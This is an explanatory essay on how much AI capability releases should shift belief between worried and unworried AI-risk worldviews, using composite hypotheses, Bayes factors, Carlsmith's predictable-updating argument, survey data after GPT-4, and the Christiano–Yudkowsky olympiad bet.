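# AI risk worldviews as composite hypotheses, and why AI releases give small Bayes factors between them

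## Composite hypotheses and how they are tested

An AI risk worldview is a broad view of how artificial intelligence will develop and how dangerous it is. On one common worldview, advanced AI will probably lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. On another, society will probably adapt to AI as it adapted to earlier technologies. When a company publishes a new AI system and shows what it can do (a capability release, or release), people argue about which worldview the news supports.

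The standard way to test two worldviews against an AI release is to compare how probable the release was under each. These probabilities are hard to work out because a claim such as "AI will probably end in catastrophe" implies nothing definite about next year's systems. Someone who believes it may expect slow progress towards a disaster many decades away, or fast progress towards one within a few years, and those expectations give very different probabilities to a striking release next spring. A worldview is therefore what statisticians call a composite hypothesis, a bundle of sub-hypotheses that are each definite enough to give a probability to an observation. The probability a worldview gives to a release is an average over its sub-hypotheses, so two worldviews can give nearly the same probability even when the people who hold them disagree enormously about where AI leads.

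### Odds, likelihoods and Bayes factors

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is even odds.

A likelihood is the probability of an observation if a given hypothesis is true. It is easy to confuse with the probability of the hypothesis itself, which is usually what people want to know. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, likelihoods express the empirical content of a hypothesis, and two hypotheses differ in that content only if they give different likelihoods to some possible outcome. If they give the same likelihood to every possible outcome, no evidence can favor one over the other.

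The Bayes factor is one hypothesis's likelihood for an observation divided by another's. A factor of 5, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains it, means that the data were five times more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give the rule for using it:

odds after the observation = Bayes factor × odds before

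Two people who start with very different odds can agree on the Bayes factor, and each then multiplies their own odds by it.

*Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) illustrates the simplest case with a coin that is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time. Five tosses give four heads. That result has a probability of 0.16 if the coin is fair and 0.41 if it is biased, so the Bayes factor is about 2.6 in favour of bias. Someone who began at even odds should now put the probability of bias at about 72%.

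Bayes factors multiply, so their logarithms add, which often makes logarithms a more convenient way to count evidence. *List of Properties*, a paper the US National Security Agency released in 2011, records that Alan Turing called a factor of ten a "ban" and a tenth of that, on the logarithmic scale, a "deciban". The more common unit now is the bit, which comes from taking logarithms to base 2, as Zack_M_Davis notes in *Amount of Evidence*. One bit is a Bayes factor of 2, two bits are a factor of 4, and a factor of ten is about 3.3 bits.

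Kass and Raftery reproduce the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale for judging the size of a Bayes factor. A factor between 1 and 3.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention", 3.2 to 10 is substantial, 10 to 100 is strong, and anything above 100 is decisive. The lowest band matters most for AI releases. Kass and Raftery present the bands as a rough description of scientific habit, and they cite a forensic statistician who wanted odds of at least 1,000 before forensic evidence alone could convict anyone.

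### A worldview's probability is a weighted average

The two coins were simple hypotheses: each fixed a single chance of heads, and each likelihood followed at once. For a composite hypothesis, *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) prescribes an extra step, which is to average the likelihoods of its members. Write W for a worldview, E for an observation, and h₁, h₂ and so on for the sub-hypotheses. Each sub-hypothesis has a weight wᵢ, the probability it has if the worldview is right, and the weights sum to one. Then

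P(E | W) = Σ wᵢ P(E | hᵢ)

The result is the marginal likelihood of E under the worldview. Kass and Raftery also call it the predictive probability, because it is the probability one would have calculated for the data before seeing any of it. The Bayes factor between two worldviews is the ratio of their marginal likelihoods.

This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose AI progress is slow, steady or fast. The probability of seeing a release well above the recent trend in the next year is 0.05 if progress is slow, 0.20 if it is steady and 0.60 if it is fast. A worried worldview and an unworried one both include all three paces, but fast progress has more weight in the worried one and slow progress has more weight in the unworried one.

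| Pace | Likelihood of the release | Worried weight | Unworried weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Steady | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Fast | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The marginal likelihoods are

worried: 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.01 + 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.29

unworried: 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.02 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.20

and the Bayes factor is 0.29 / 0.20 = 1.45, or 0.54 bits. Someone who gave the worried worldview a probability of 10%, and the unworried one the other 90%, had odds of 1 to 9. Those odds become 1.45 to 9, and the 10% becomes about 14%. That is a real update in the expected direction, and it sits well inside Jeffreys's bottom band.

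The Bayes factor for fast progress against slow progress, by contrast, is 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, which counts as strong on the same scale. When people feel that a release "obviously" vindicates someone, I suspect it is often because they have computed this factor and treated it as the factor between the worldviews.

That comparison assumes that everyone in the worried camp believes in fast progress and everyone in the unworried camp believes in slow progress. In the example, the unworried worldview gives fast progress a weight of only 0.15, but this accounts for 0.09 of its total of 0.20, nearly half.

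Comparing only the sub-hypothesis that did best in each worldview errs in the opposite direction. That sub-hypothesis is fast progress in both worldviews, with a likelihood of 0.60, so the ratio would be exactly 1 and the release would not favour either worldview. Kass and Raftery state that a Bayes factor averages over the possibilities within a hypothesis and does not maximise over them. The result therefore depends on how those possibilities are weighted. In a worked case in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, the Bayes factor falls from 2.6 to 1.3 when the assumed spread of possible effects widens from 0.2 to 1.0.

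### Most of the evidence goes to the pace

The release carries a lot of information, mostly about the pace of progress. Bayes's rule applies within each worldview as well as between worldviews. It multiplies each weight by its likelihood, then divides by the marginal likelihood so that the new weights sum to one. In the worried worldview, the weight on fast progress becomes 0.18 / 0.29, or 0.62.

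| Pace | Worried, before | Worried, after | Unworried, before | Unworried, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.20 | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Steady | 0.50 | 0.345 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fast | 0.30 | 0.621 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The weight on fast progress doubles in the worried worldview and triples in the unworried one. The evidence favors fast progress over the other two paces combined by 1.9 bits within the worried worldview and 2.2 bits within the unworried one. The same evidence favors one worldview over the other by 0.54 bits.

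After the release, the person who started at 10% on the worried worldview raises their probability of fast progress, averaged over both worldviews, from 16.5% to 47%. Their probability of the worried worldview rises only from 10% to 14%. If pace is a crux for this person (a question whose answer would change their estimate of AI risk), they may become much more alarmed while barely changing their mind about which worldview is right.

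### A cap on the Bayes factor

In the example, a more spectacular release, or several in a row, would not raise the Bayes factor much, because the weights alone limit how large it can be.

Let wᵢ be the worried weights and uᵢ the unworried ones, and let M be the largest of the ratios wᵢ / uᵢ. The ratios here are 0.5 for slow progress, 1.11 for steady and 2 for fast, so M is 2. By the definition of M, no wᵢ exceeds M × uᵢ. Put that into the formula for the marginal likelihood:

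P(E | worried) = Σ wᵢ P(E | hᵢ) ≤ M × Σ uᵢ P(E | hᵢ) = M × P(E | unworried)

Dividing both sides by P(E | unworried) shows that the Bayes factor is at most M. The proof assumes only that each pace gives E the same likelihood in both worldviews, so the bound holds whether E is one release, a hundred releases, or a leaked document that reveals the pace of progress exactly. The same argument with the smallest ratio gives a lower bound of 0.5, so no evidence about pace can favour the unworried worldview by more than a factor of 2 either.

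Another way to see it is that the Bayes factor is an average of the weight ratios, taken with the unworried weights as they stand after the observation. Those were 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, and

0.10 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1.11 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45

Evidence of fast progress moves the average towards 2 by shifting weight to the last term, but the average cannot exceed 2 because no term is larger than that.

A factor of 2 raises the person at 10% to odds of 2 to 9, or 18%. No amount of news about pace can justify a probability above that or below about 5%. A factor of 2 is still in the lowest band of Jeffreys's scale.

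The cap is an instance of a general theorem called the data-processing inequality. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) surveys a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are, including the logarithm of the largest ratio between them. By these measures, if one quantity influences another by the same rule under both distributions, the distributions of the second quantity are never further apart than those of the first. Here the first quantity is the pace and the second is whatever people observe.

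The cap is also practical because it requires only the weights. Nobody has a statistical model that yields the likelihood of a particular AI release, so any number for it is a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that when likelihoods are vague, bounds on their ratio may still be available and can be useful.

### Why repeated releases do not multiply

Suppose that three well-above-trend releases arrive in three successive years, and that for any given pace, these releases are independent and equally probable.

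| Releases | Fast against slow | Worried against unworried | A 10% credence becomes | Weight on fast: worried | Weight on fast: unworried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 1.45 | 13.9% | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 144 | 1.76 | 16.4% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 1.91 | 17.5% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| No limit | No limit | 2 | 18.2% | 1 | 1 |

The evidence for fast progress over slow grows rapidly, while the evidence for one worldview over the other rises slowly toward its limit. By the third release, both worldviews have at least nine-tenths of their weight on fast progress, so their predictions about future releases are almost the same, and a fourth release would barely help distinguish them.

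Multiplying 1.45 by itself would give 2.10 for two releases and 3.05 for three, both above the cap. This is a mistake because it treats the releases as independent given the worldview, when they are independent only given the pace. The first release shifts the weights, and with the new weights the worried worldview gives a second release a probability of 0.44 and the unworried one gives it 0.365. The second release therefore contributes a factor of only 1.21, and the two releases together give 1.76. Kass and Raftery describe the general procedure, which is to score each new observation by the probability the hypothesis gave it in light of all the earlier ones. They add that a Bayes factor calculated this way compares two records of prediction and does not require either hypothesis to be strictly true, which makes it suitable for comparing worldviews.

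An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, warns of the same mistake in arguments about AI. In its example, someone's model of AI development did not predict that training on human feedback would control the behaviour of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, as well as it does. This is evidence against the model. But once feedback training is known to work, most models also predict that other methods of steering a language model will work, so each new paper on such a method is not further evidence against that person's model. The essay also suggests that if the product of someone's Bayes factors is enormous but no single observation seemed revealing to them, they have probably counted the same evidence several times.

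### Expected evidence from one release

The Bayes factor of 1.45 applies if the release happens. Usually it does not, and that is evidence too. The probability of a year without such a release is 0.71 under the worried worldview and 0.80 under the unworried one, so the Bayes factor is 0.89, and a 10% credence in the worried worldview falls to 9%.

To find out how much a year of waiting should teach, average the logarithm of the Bayes factor over both outcomes. If the worried worldview is right, the release comes with probability 0.29 and gives 0.54 bits in its favour, and it fails to come with probability 0.71 and gives 0.17 bits against:

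0.29 × 0.536 − 0.71 × 0.172 ≈ 0.033 bits

If the unworried worldview is right, the same sum gives about 0.031 bits in its favour, so the expected evidence is about 0.03 bits either way. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best-known member of the family that van Erven and Harremoës survey. By comparison, if progress is fast, one year gives an expected 1.65 bits in favour of fast over slow progress, about fifty times as much.

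Thirty such years would not add up to a bit, because the releases are not independent. The data-processing inequality also holds for expected evidence, so the total cannot exceed what one would learn on average from being told the pace. With these weights, that is about 0.18 bits, whichever worldview is right. A precise score for each system carries more information than a yes or no on whether it beat the trend, but if the score depends only on pace, the total still cannot exceed 0.18 bits on average or one bit at most.

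### When the cap fails

The cap holds only if both worldviews contain the same sub-hypotheses and each sub-hypothesis gives the observation the same likelihood in both.

The cap fails most plainly when one worldview gives a sub-hypothesis no weight. Suppose the unworried worldview gave fast progress no weight and split its weight evenly between slow and steady progress. The largest ratio is then 0.30 divided by zero, which van Erven and Harremoës treat as infinite, so the Bayes factor has no upper limit. It is 2.3 after one release, 6.0 after two, and 17 after three. People who say flatly that AI will never do a certain thing make their worldview testable in this way, because the evidence against it can be very strong if that thing happens.

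A tiny weight is better than none, but it leaves a high cap on the Bayes factor. If the unworried weights were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the cap would be 30. That would be a poor estimate of the Bayes factor from any particular release. The first release would still give only 2.2, the second would bring the total to 5.3, and the third to 11.

The condition on likelihoods fails when an observation bears on something besides pace. Suppose each worldview divides fast progress by whether people can control the resulting systems. The worried worldview puts 0.24 of its 0.30 on "fast and uncontrollable" and 0.06 on "fast and controllable". The unworried one puts 0.01 of its 0.15 on the former and 0.14 on the latter. The largest ratio of weights is now 24. A release that shows only how capable a system is has a likelihood of 0.60 under both kinds of fast progress, so they act as a single sub-hypothesis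 and the cap remains 2. An observation that is much more likely if systems are uncontrollable can give a Bayes factor far above 2. How strongly a piece of AI news can favor one worldview therefore depends on which sub-hypotheses it separates and whether the worldviews weight those differently.

The cap also assumes that the weights were fixed before the observation, since someone who adjusts them afterwards can produce almost any factor. It applies only to the comparison between two worldviews. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry stresses that a hypothesis that beats every listed rival may still lose to one that nobody has yet formulated, so a modest factor between two worldviews does not guarantee that either describes the world well.

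### Overlap, not vagueness, makes the factor small

A prediction is diffuse if it spreads its probability over many outcomes and sharp if it concentrates it on a few. Worldviews make diffuse predictions, but that does not explain why the Bayes factors between them are small, or at least not fully.

Another invented case has ten possible outcomes, numbered 1 to 10. One worldview gives outcomes 1 to 5 a probability of 0.18 each and outcomes 6 to 10 a probability of 0.02 each. The other worldview reverses these probabilities. Both worldviews are diffuse, since neither gives any single outcome a probability above 0.18. Yet every outcome gives a Bayes factor of 9 in favor of one worldview or the other, and two independent observations that favor the same worldview give a combined Bayes factor of 81.

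Now take two worldviews that both assign probability 1 to steady progress. Their predictions about pace are as sharp as the three-pace example allows, but both give the release a probability of 0.20, so the Bayes factor is 1 and no record of releases, however long, will distinguish them.

The two cases differ in how much the worldviews' predictions overlap. Overlap is the sum, across all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities assigned to each. It is 1 for identical predictions and 0 for predictions with nothing in common. The ten-outcome worldviews overlap by 0.2. The worried and unworried worldviews, which assign probabilities to release and no release, overlap by 0.20 + 0.71 = 0.91. Diffuseness does matter when a diffuse hypothesis is compared with a sharp one that turns out to be right, because a broad spread of possibilities lowers the marginal likelihood, as *Statistical methods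 for linguistic research* notes. But when both hypotheses are diffuse, this can lower both marginal likelihoods and cancel in the ratio.

The overlap between two worldviews' predictions depends on all possible outcomes, but a Bayes factor depends only on the outcome that occurs. Two worldviews can therefore make nearly identical predictions overall and still differ twentyfold on a rare event, if one gives it a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.0005. Observing that event would be strong evidence for the first worldview, but even if that worldview is right, the event has only a 1% chance of occurring.

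## GPT-4's release in 2023 and the rise in worry

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and many people who had not worried much about AI became far more worried after trying it. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether such a release should have made them more worried. He was writing about the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

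His answer depends on what people expected beforehand. Someone who did not expect AI to get so much better so soon learned something from GPT-4 and could reasonably become more worried. So could someone who got other unexpected evidence around the same time, such as experts signing open letters about the danger or quitting their jobs. But a person who had followed the trend and expected a system about as good as GPT-4 could have taken that into account before the release. If that person's estimate of the risk still jumped, something was probably wrong with their estimate either before or after the release.

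### Expected changes must average out

The argument rests on a rule about averages. A person's credence in a claim, the probability they give it, should equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later, each weighted by how likely it is. Carlsmith illustrates this with GPT-6, which was then years away. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and if it is not, at 10%. Their credence today should be

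0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%

This person is 80% sure that their credence will rise, which is fine because an unlikely fall of 32 points balances the likely rise of 8. It would be a mistake to say 10% today and then 50% after seeing a system they already expected to see.

Carlsmith shows how that mistake could cost money. Suppose the person now believes that a scary-smart GPT-6 would leave them at only 20%. They agree that, if such a system appears, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. The system appears, they find themselves at 50%, and they have to sell for $30 something they now value at $50. (He sets aside the problem of collecting on such a bet.)

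### The limit on expected increases

The same rule limits how large an increase anyone should expect. Carlsmith states, without deriving it, that nobody should see more than a 50% chance of their credence doubling, or more than a 10% chance of it rising tenfold.

Let p be today's credence and q the later one, so that the average of q is p. Let r be the probability that q turns out to be at least x times p. Those cases contribute at least r × xp to the average, and the remaining cases cannot contribute less than zero. Therefore

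p ≥ r × xp, which gives r ≤ 1/x

The limit also applies to the chance that the person's credence *ever* reaches x times p before some final date. The person could record their credence when it first gets that high, or on the final date if it never does. The average of the recorded credence is still p, so the same derivation applies.

A 50% chance of doubling is possible only if the credence otherwise falls to zero. Most people cannot imagine a release that would reassure them so completely, so their chance of doubling must be below 50%. If someone's credence is 5% and they think nothing could bring it below 2.5%, their chance r of reaching 10% must satisfy 5 ≥ 10r + 2.5(1 − r), so r is at most one in three.

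The limit is strictest for very small probabilities. Carlsmith takes the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a one in 50,000 chance that they will ever raise it to 1%. If they also thought it more likely than not that GPT-6 would be as impressive as it proves to be, their estimate should still be below one in 2.5 million after they see it. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99% gives survival one chance in 10,000, so they should think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

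*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study from April and May 2023 in which worried and sceptical forecasters debated AI risk. One sceptic, whose initial forecast was 0.000001%, said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic noticed, unprompted, that this put the current forecast below the average of its expected future values, and raised it tenfold. The sceptic later raised it tenfold again, while admitting to having little logic for the second increase.

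Some people doubt that a single credence is the right thing to ask for. Carlsmith reports that Thorstad is not convinced that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense at present. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI risk involves ignorance more than randomness. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. Asked how confident to be that a star will come up, one could answer 1/6. Asked whether a star *could* come up, one could answer 4/6. Someone who switched from the first kind of answer to the second after GPT-4 would report four times the risk without having learned anything. The limit does not forbid this, because the two numbers are answers to different questions. It applies to people who mean their number as a betting probability and trust their own later judgement. For example, someone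 with a fear of flying who knows that boarding will make a crash seem more likely has no reason to raise their estimate in advance.

### Nearer AI and a change of worldview

A rise in someone's estimate of AI risk does not reveal which worldview has gained. An estimate of the risk by a given date is roughly a product of two numbers:

risk by the date = chance of powerful AI by the date × risk given such AI

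A release can raise someone's probability that powerful AI will arrive by some date without changing their estimate of the risk given such AI. For example, a person might put the first at 50% and the second at 10%, for a total risk of 5%. If an impressive release persuades them that such AI is nearer, and they raise the 50% to 65%, the total becomes 6.5%, and they are right to be more worried.

Suppose this person gives the worried worldview a probability of 10% and the unworried one 90%. If powerful AI arrives, the risk is 55% under the worried worldview and 5% under the unworried one, for a weighted average of 10%. If fast and slow progress have the same weights under both worldviews, the release was equally probable under both. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the probability of the worried worldview stays at 10%.

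People who fully accept either worldview also become more worried. The estimate rises from 27.5% to 35.75% in the worried camp and from 2.5% to 3.25% in the unworried one. The gap between the camps widens from 25 to 32.5 percentage points, although the release gives nobody a reason to change sides.

A different kind of evidence could favour the worried worldview by a factor of 2 without bearing on timing. The total would then rise by a similar amount.

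| | Powerful AI by the date | Risk given such AI | Total risk | Probability of the worried worldview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| After news that AI is nearer | 65% | 10% | 6.5% | 10% |
| After evidence for the worried worldview | 50% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 18.2% |

It would be hard to tell from this person's total alone which kind of news they had received. Real releases usually bring some of both kinds, since worried people tend to put more weight on fast progress. Holding the 10% fixed is also a simplification. If powerful AI comes sooner, people have less time to prepare, so both camps might raise their estimates of the risk given such AI.

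News about timing can raise a dated estimate only so far. In the example, certainty that powerful AI will arrive by the date takes the total to 10% and no higher. The room is smaller for distant dates. In the 2023 study, as Rosenberg and colleagues report, the median sceptic put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90% and the median worried participant put it at 88%. For people with those views, certainty about its arrival would multiply the risk by 2100 by only 1.11 and 1.14. (A forecaster who fears only some far more capable kind of AI would have more room.)

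In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant sort of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a 7.7% risk given such AI, so news about timing alone could have raised his estimate to at most 7.7%. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate, which means that he had also changed his mind about how dangerous such systems would be. Carlsmith wonders whether he got evidence strong enough to justify this, and allows that he may simply have been wrong in 2021. If so, his estimate could have risen a lot because he corrected a mistake, without any new evidence for either worldview.

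### When growing worry is predictable

Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect new evidence to move them towards what they already believe. A sceptic about AI risk should therefore expect to become less worried as the years pass, and one who keeps getting more worried should suspect an error. But Carlsmith gives an exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace.

A boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign one mile ahead to indicate that. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passenger, so the chance of death is now 8%. If the boat passes the one-mile point without seeing a sign, that chance rises to 10%. At the start, the passenger can be 80% sure of becoming more worried and 92% sure of surviving.

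The same can happen with AI. Someone might think that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what people can do) will probably exist by 2070, that it carries a small risk of catastrophe, and that good evidence about the danger will not come early. This person should gradually become more worried as AI keeps advancing, then less worried if artificial general intelligence arrives and proves safe. The increase should be small, though. The missing sign justifies a rise of only two points, so the passenger who sees no sign and jumps to 50% has also changed their mind in some other way.

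Evidence can also mislead for a long time. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening in the next 25 years, is equally likely in each of them, and would come without warning. After 20 quiet years, the chance that it is still to come is 0.04 / 0.84, or about 5%. Even if it happens in year 23, people who reason correctly will grow steadily less worried until then. So Carlsmith's rule of thumb fails in some cases, as he accepts. A weaker rule always holds, which is that later credence in a claim, averaged over all the cases in which the claim is false, is no higher than today's. In the river example, passengers who go on to survive have an average credence in death of 7.8% after the one-mile point, slightly below the original 8%, although 78% of them saw their own credence rise.

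### Researchers' dates moved more than their risk estimates

A large survey from the months after GPT-4's release suggests that views on AI timing and AI risk can change separately in practice. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey in 2022. Between 2016 and 2022 the date had moved by only one year.

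The answers about extinction look much steadier. In both 2022 and 2023, a majority of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one version of the question in the 2023 survey.

That question asked about "future AI advances" and set no date. News that AI is nearer raises the risk of a catastrophe by 2050, for example, but it need not change the risk that AI ever causes one. If the researchers had learned mainly about timing, we would therefore expect their answers to stay steady. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Most answers could have stayed above 5% while changing a good deal, and the two surveys did not follow the same people. The forecasts of timing were also uneven. For 32 specific tasks in both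 surveys, the expected date moved earlier by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The survey also cannot separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of the other AI products and public warnings that year.

### Reassurance from the public response

GPT-4's release led policymakers and the public to pay more attention to AI risk, and that attention reassured some worried people, separately from how the model behaved. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2023 study just as this attention was growing. Six of the 11 "concerned" participants lowered their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the increased attention.

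One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a shift in public opinion that had culminated in a statement by leading figures in AI. Another went from 25% to 20% because people had taken the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, but said the original forecast had not really included it, so part of that change corrected an omission. Three people's stated reasons are enough to show that a striking release can lower someone's estimate, but not how often it does.

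Alarm among experts had the opposite effect on one of the sceptics, whose estimate started at 0.1%, reached 0.3% at one point and finished at 0.2%. The estimate rose partly because the participant gained a better sense of how much risk the technology's own developers, including Geoffrey Hinton, saw. Expert alarm gives someone who doubts the danger evidence that it is real, while someone who already believes in the danger may learn more about whether society will respond.

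In the invented example, a release raises the chance of powerful AI by the date from 50% to 65%. If the public response also lowers the risk given such AI from 10% to 7%, the overall risk falls slightly, from 5% to 4.55%. Any figure below 7.7% would have offset the earlier arrival. A quick public response is also plausibly more likely under the unworried worldview, in which society adapts. A person could therefore have ended 2023 expecting powerful AI sooner and giving the unworried worldview slightly more credence, while reporting almost the same overall risk as before.

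## Forecasts of AI gold at the mathematical olympiad

People on both sides of an argument often say that a striking AI release fits what they expected, which is harder to do if they wrote down probabilities beforehand. In 2021 and 2022, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded their probabilities that an AI would reach gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students face six hard problems. Christiano said under 8%, and Yudkowsky said over 16%.

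AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which favors Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by a Bayes factor of 2. That factor does not carry over to the question of whether AI is dangerous, because both men had spent years working to prevent an AI catastrophe. They disagreed about how AI would become powerful, and the olympiad turned out to be a weak test even of that.

### Smooth progress or sudden insights

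Christiano expected powerful AI to come from growing investment and a long series of small improvements. In a September 2021 conversation with Christiano and Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra explained Christiano's view by comparing AI to flight. The Wright brothers flew their aeroplane at Kitty Hawk in 1903, but aircraft changed travel only after decades of further investment. On Christiano's view, AI had already had its equivalent of that first flight, and the large effects would come from the long development that followed. He also thought big leaps become rarer as more people work in a field, because a small team is then less likely to find something everyone else has missed.

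Yudkowsky thought that artificial general intelligence could arrive as the aeroplane did, with little warning from trends in the surrounding industry. He expected it to need at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four, and doubted that enlarging existing networks would be enough. In an earlier discussion with Christiano that month, he argued that inventors often build unprecedented prototypes on the margins of a big field, where few others are investing. His examples were the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor.

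These views seem to predict different things. Christiano said that in a crowded field he would be surprised to see a clever innovation help more than quadrupling spending on computation. He and Yudkowsky tested this against the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Christiano read the original paper as showing that the transformer cut computation by a factor of about 100 for English–German translation and about 10 for English–French. He accepted that this counted against his view, but thought that many other data points supported it and that such jumps were getting smaller. Yudkowsky expected more jumps of that size.

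### Why a near-term test was hard to find

Yudkowsky and Christiano still struggled to find a forecast that would resolve soon and on which they differed. Cotra suggested betting on how many of a basket of performance measures would rise above trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky expected this to fail because he and Christiano would both look up the trend and forecast from it. He later explained in a comment that in his story business goes on as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, while in Christiano's, growth stays smooth until it ends the world smoothly. A forecaster who accepted either story would therefore extend current trends for the next few years.

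Yudkowsky's expectations also covered a wide range of outcomes. He told Christiano that he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two years. He said his worldview "permits but does not mandate" occasional announcements of brilliant new techniques.

Yudkowsky could name events that would favour Christiano, such as a $10 trillion training run or ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year. But Christiano did not claim that these would happen soon, so their absence would not be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Christiano gave a one in three chance that an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, before the world economy grew by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky guessed 40% to 65% for a machine proof at any time before the end of the world, depending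 on how much time was left. The two questions differ a little, but even Yudkowsky's highest estimate gives a Bayes factor just under 2.

Christiano did not mind if their real disagreement had no near-term consequences, but he said that Yudkowsky should then not claim credit for his worldview's predictions or say that the opposing worldview's predictions had been poor. That seems right, and it applies to anyone who says that a release has vindicated them but cannot name a forecast on which the other side would have done worse.

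Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the olympiad in November 2021, while talking about programs that prove theorems. Few people had invested in such programs, and Christiano later remarked that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. This is probably why they disagreed, since each had to rely on intuition. Yudkowsky found it easy to imagine sudden success, while Christiano thought the hardest olympiad problems would be very hard for machines.

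### One bit for gold, an eighth of a bit for no gold

In 2022, prompted by OpenAI's news that it had solved some formal mathematics problems, Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out both forecasts and what he would conclude from each result. To count, an AI that existed before the contest had to win gold under its time limits in one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. After emailing Yudkowsky, he treated the other forecast as exactly 16%. With 8% for Christiano, the arithmetic is

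gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, or 1 bit for Yudkowsky

no gold: 0.92 / 0.84 = 1.10, or 0.13 bits for Christiano

Someone who began at even odds between the two men, and took their numbers at face value, would put 67% on Yudkowsky's view after a gold, but only 52% on Christiano's after four years without one. Both men thought that no gold was by far the more likely result, so it would be only weak evidence for Christiano. It would take nearly eight such failures, on independent questions, to balance one success.

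Averaging over both results, as with the yearly releases in the invented example, gives the evidence they should have expected:

if Yudkowsky is right: 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits

if Christiano is right: 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1 ≈ 0.04 bits

The best test that two well-informed opponents could find had an expected yield of about a twentieth of a bit of evidence. They would have needed 20 to 25 independent questions of this quality to expect one bit. Christiano said he would have preferred a bigger portfolio of bets.

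Gold was also a noisy measure of what Christiano had in mind. In some years a contestant can win gold by solving only four of the six problems, and an AI would get four yearly attempts, so one of those years might well be easy. A former contestant who had served on the jury of another olympiad commented that a program could probably already solve most of the geometry problems. In a year like 2015, a specialised program might reach a gold score without coming close to solving the hardest problem. Christiano therefore separately gave a probability of under 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years. If Yudkowsky had given 16% for that too, a solution would have given a Bayes factor of 4.

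### The updates Christiano announced

Christiano also said that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A gold might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes enormously powerful, from 30% to 50%. He would take a gold as evidence that progress depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on gradual scaling.

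The Bayes factors behind these updates follow from his numbers. He gave gold an 8% chance, and his expected changes must average to zero, so he should have expected a small fall if no AI won gold.

| Claim | Before | After gold | Bayes factor from gold | After no gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2.0 | 23.7% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 2.3 | 28.3% |

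Both factors fall in Jeffreys's lowest band, yet one of them, 2.3, shifts Christiano's probability by 20 percentage points. A modest factor changes a probability most when it starts near even odds. The same factor would raise a probability of 1% to 2.3%.

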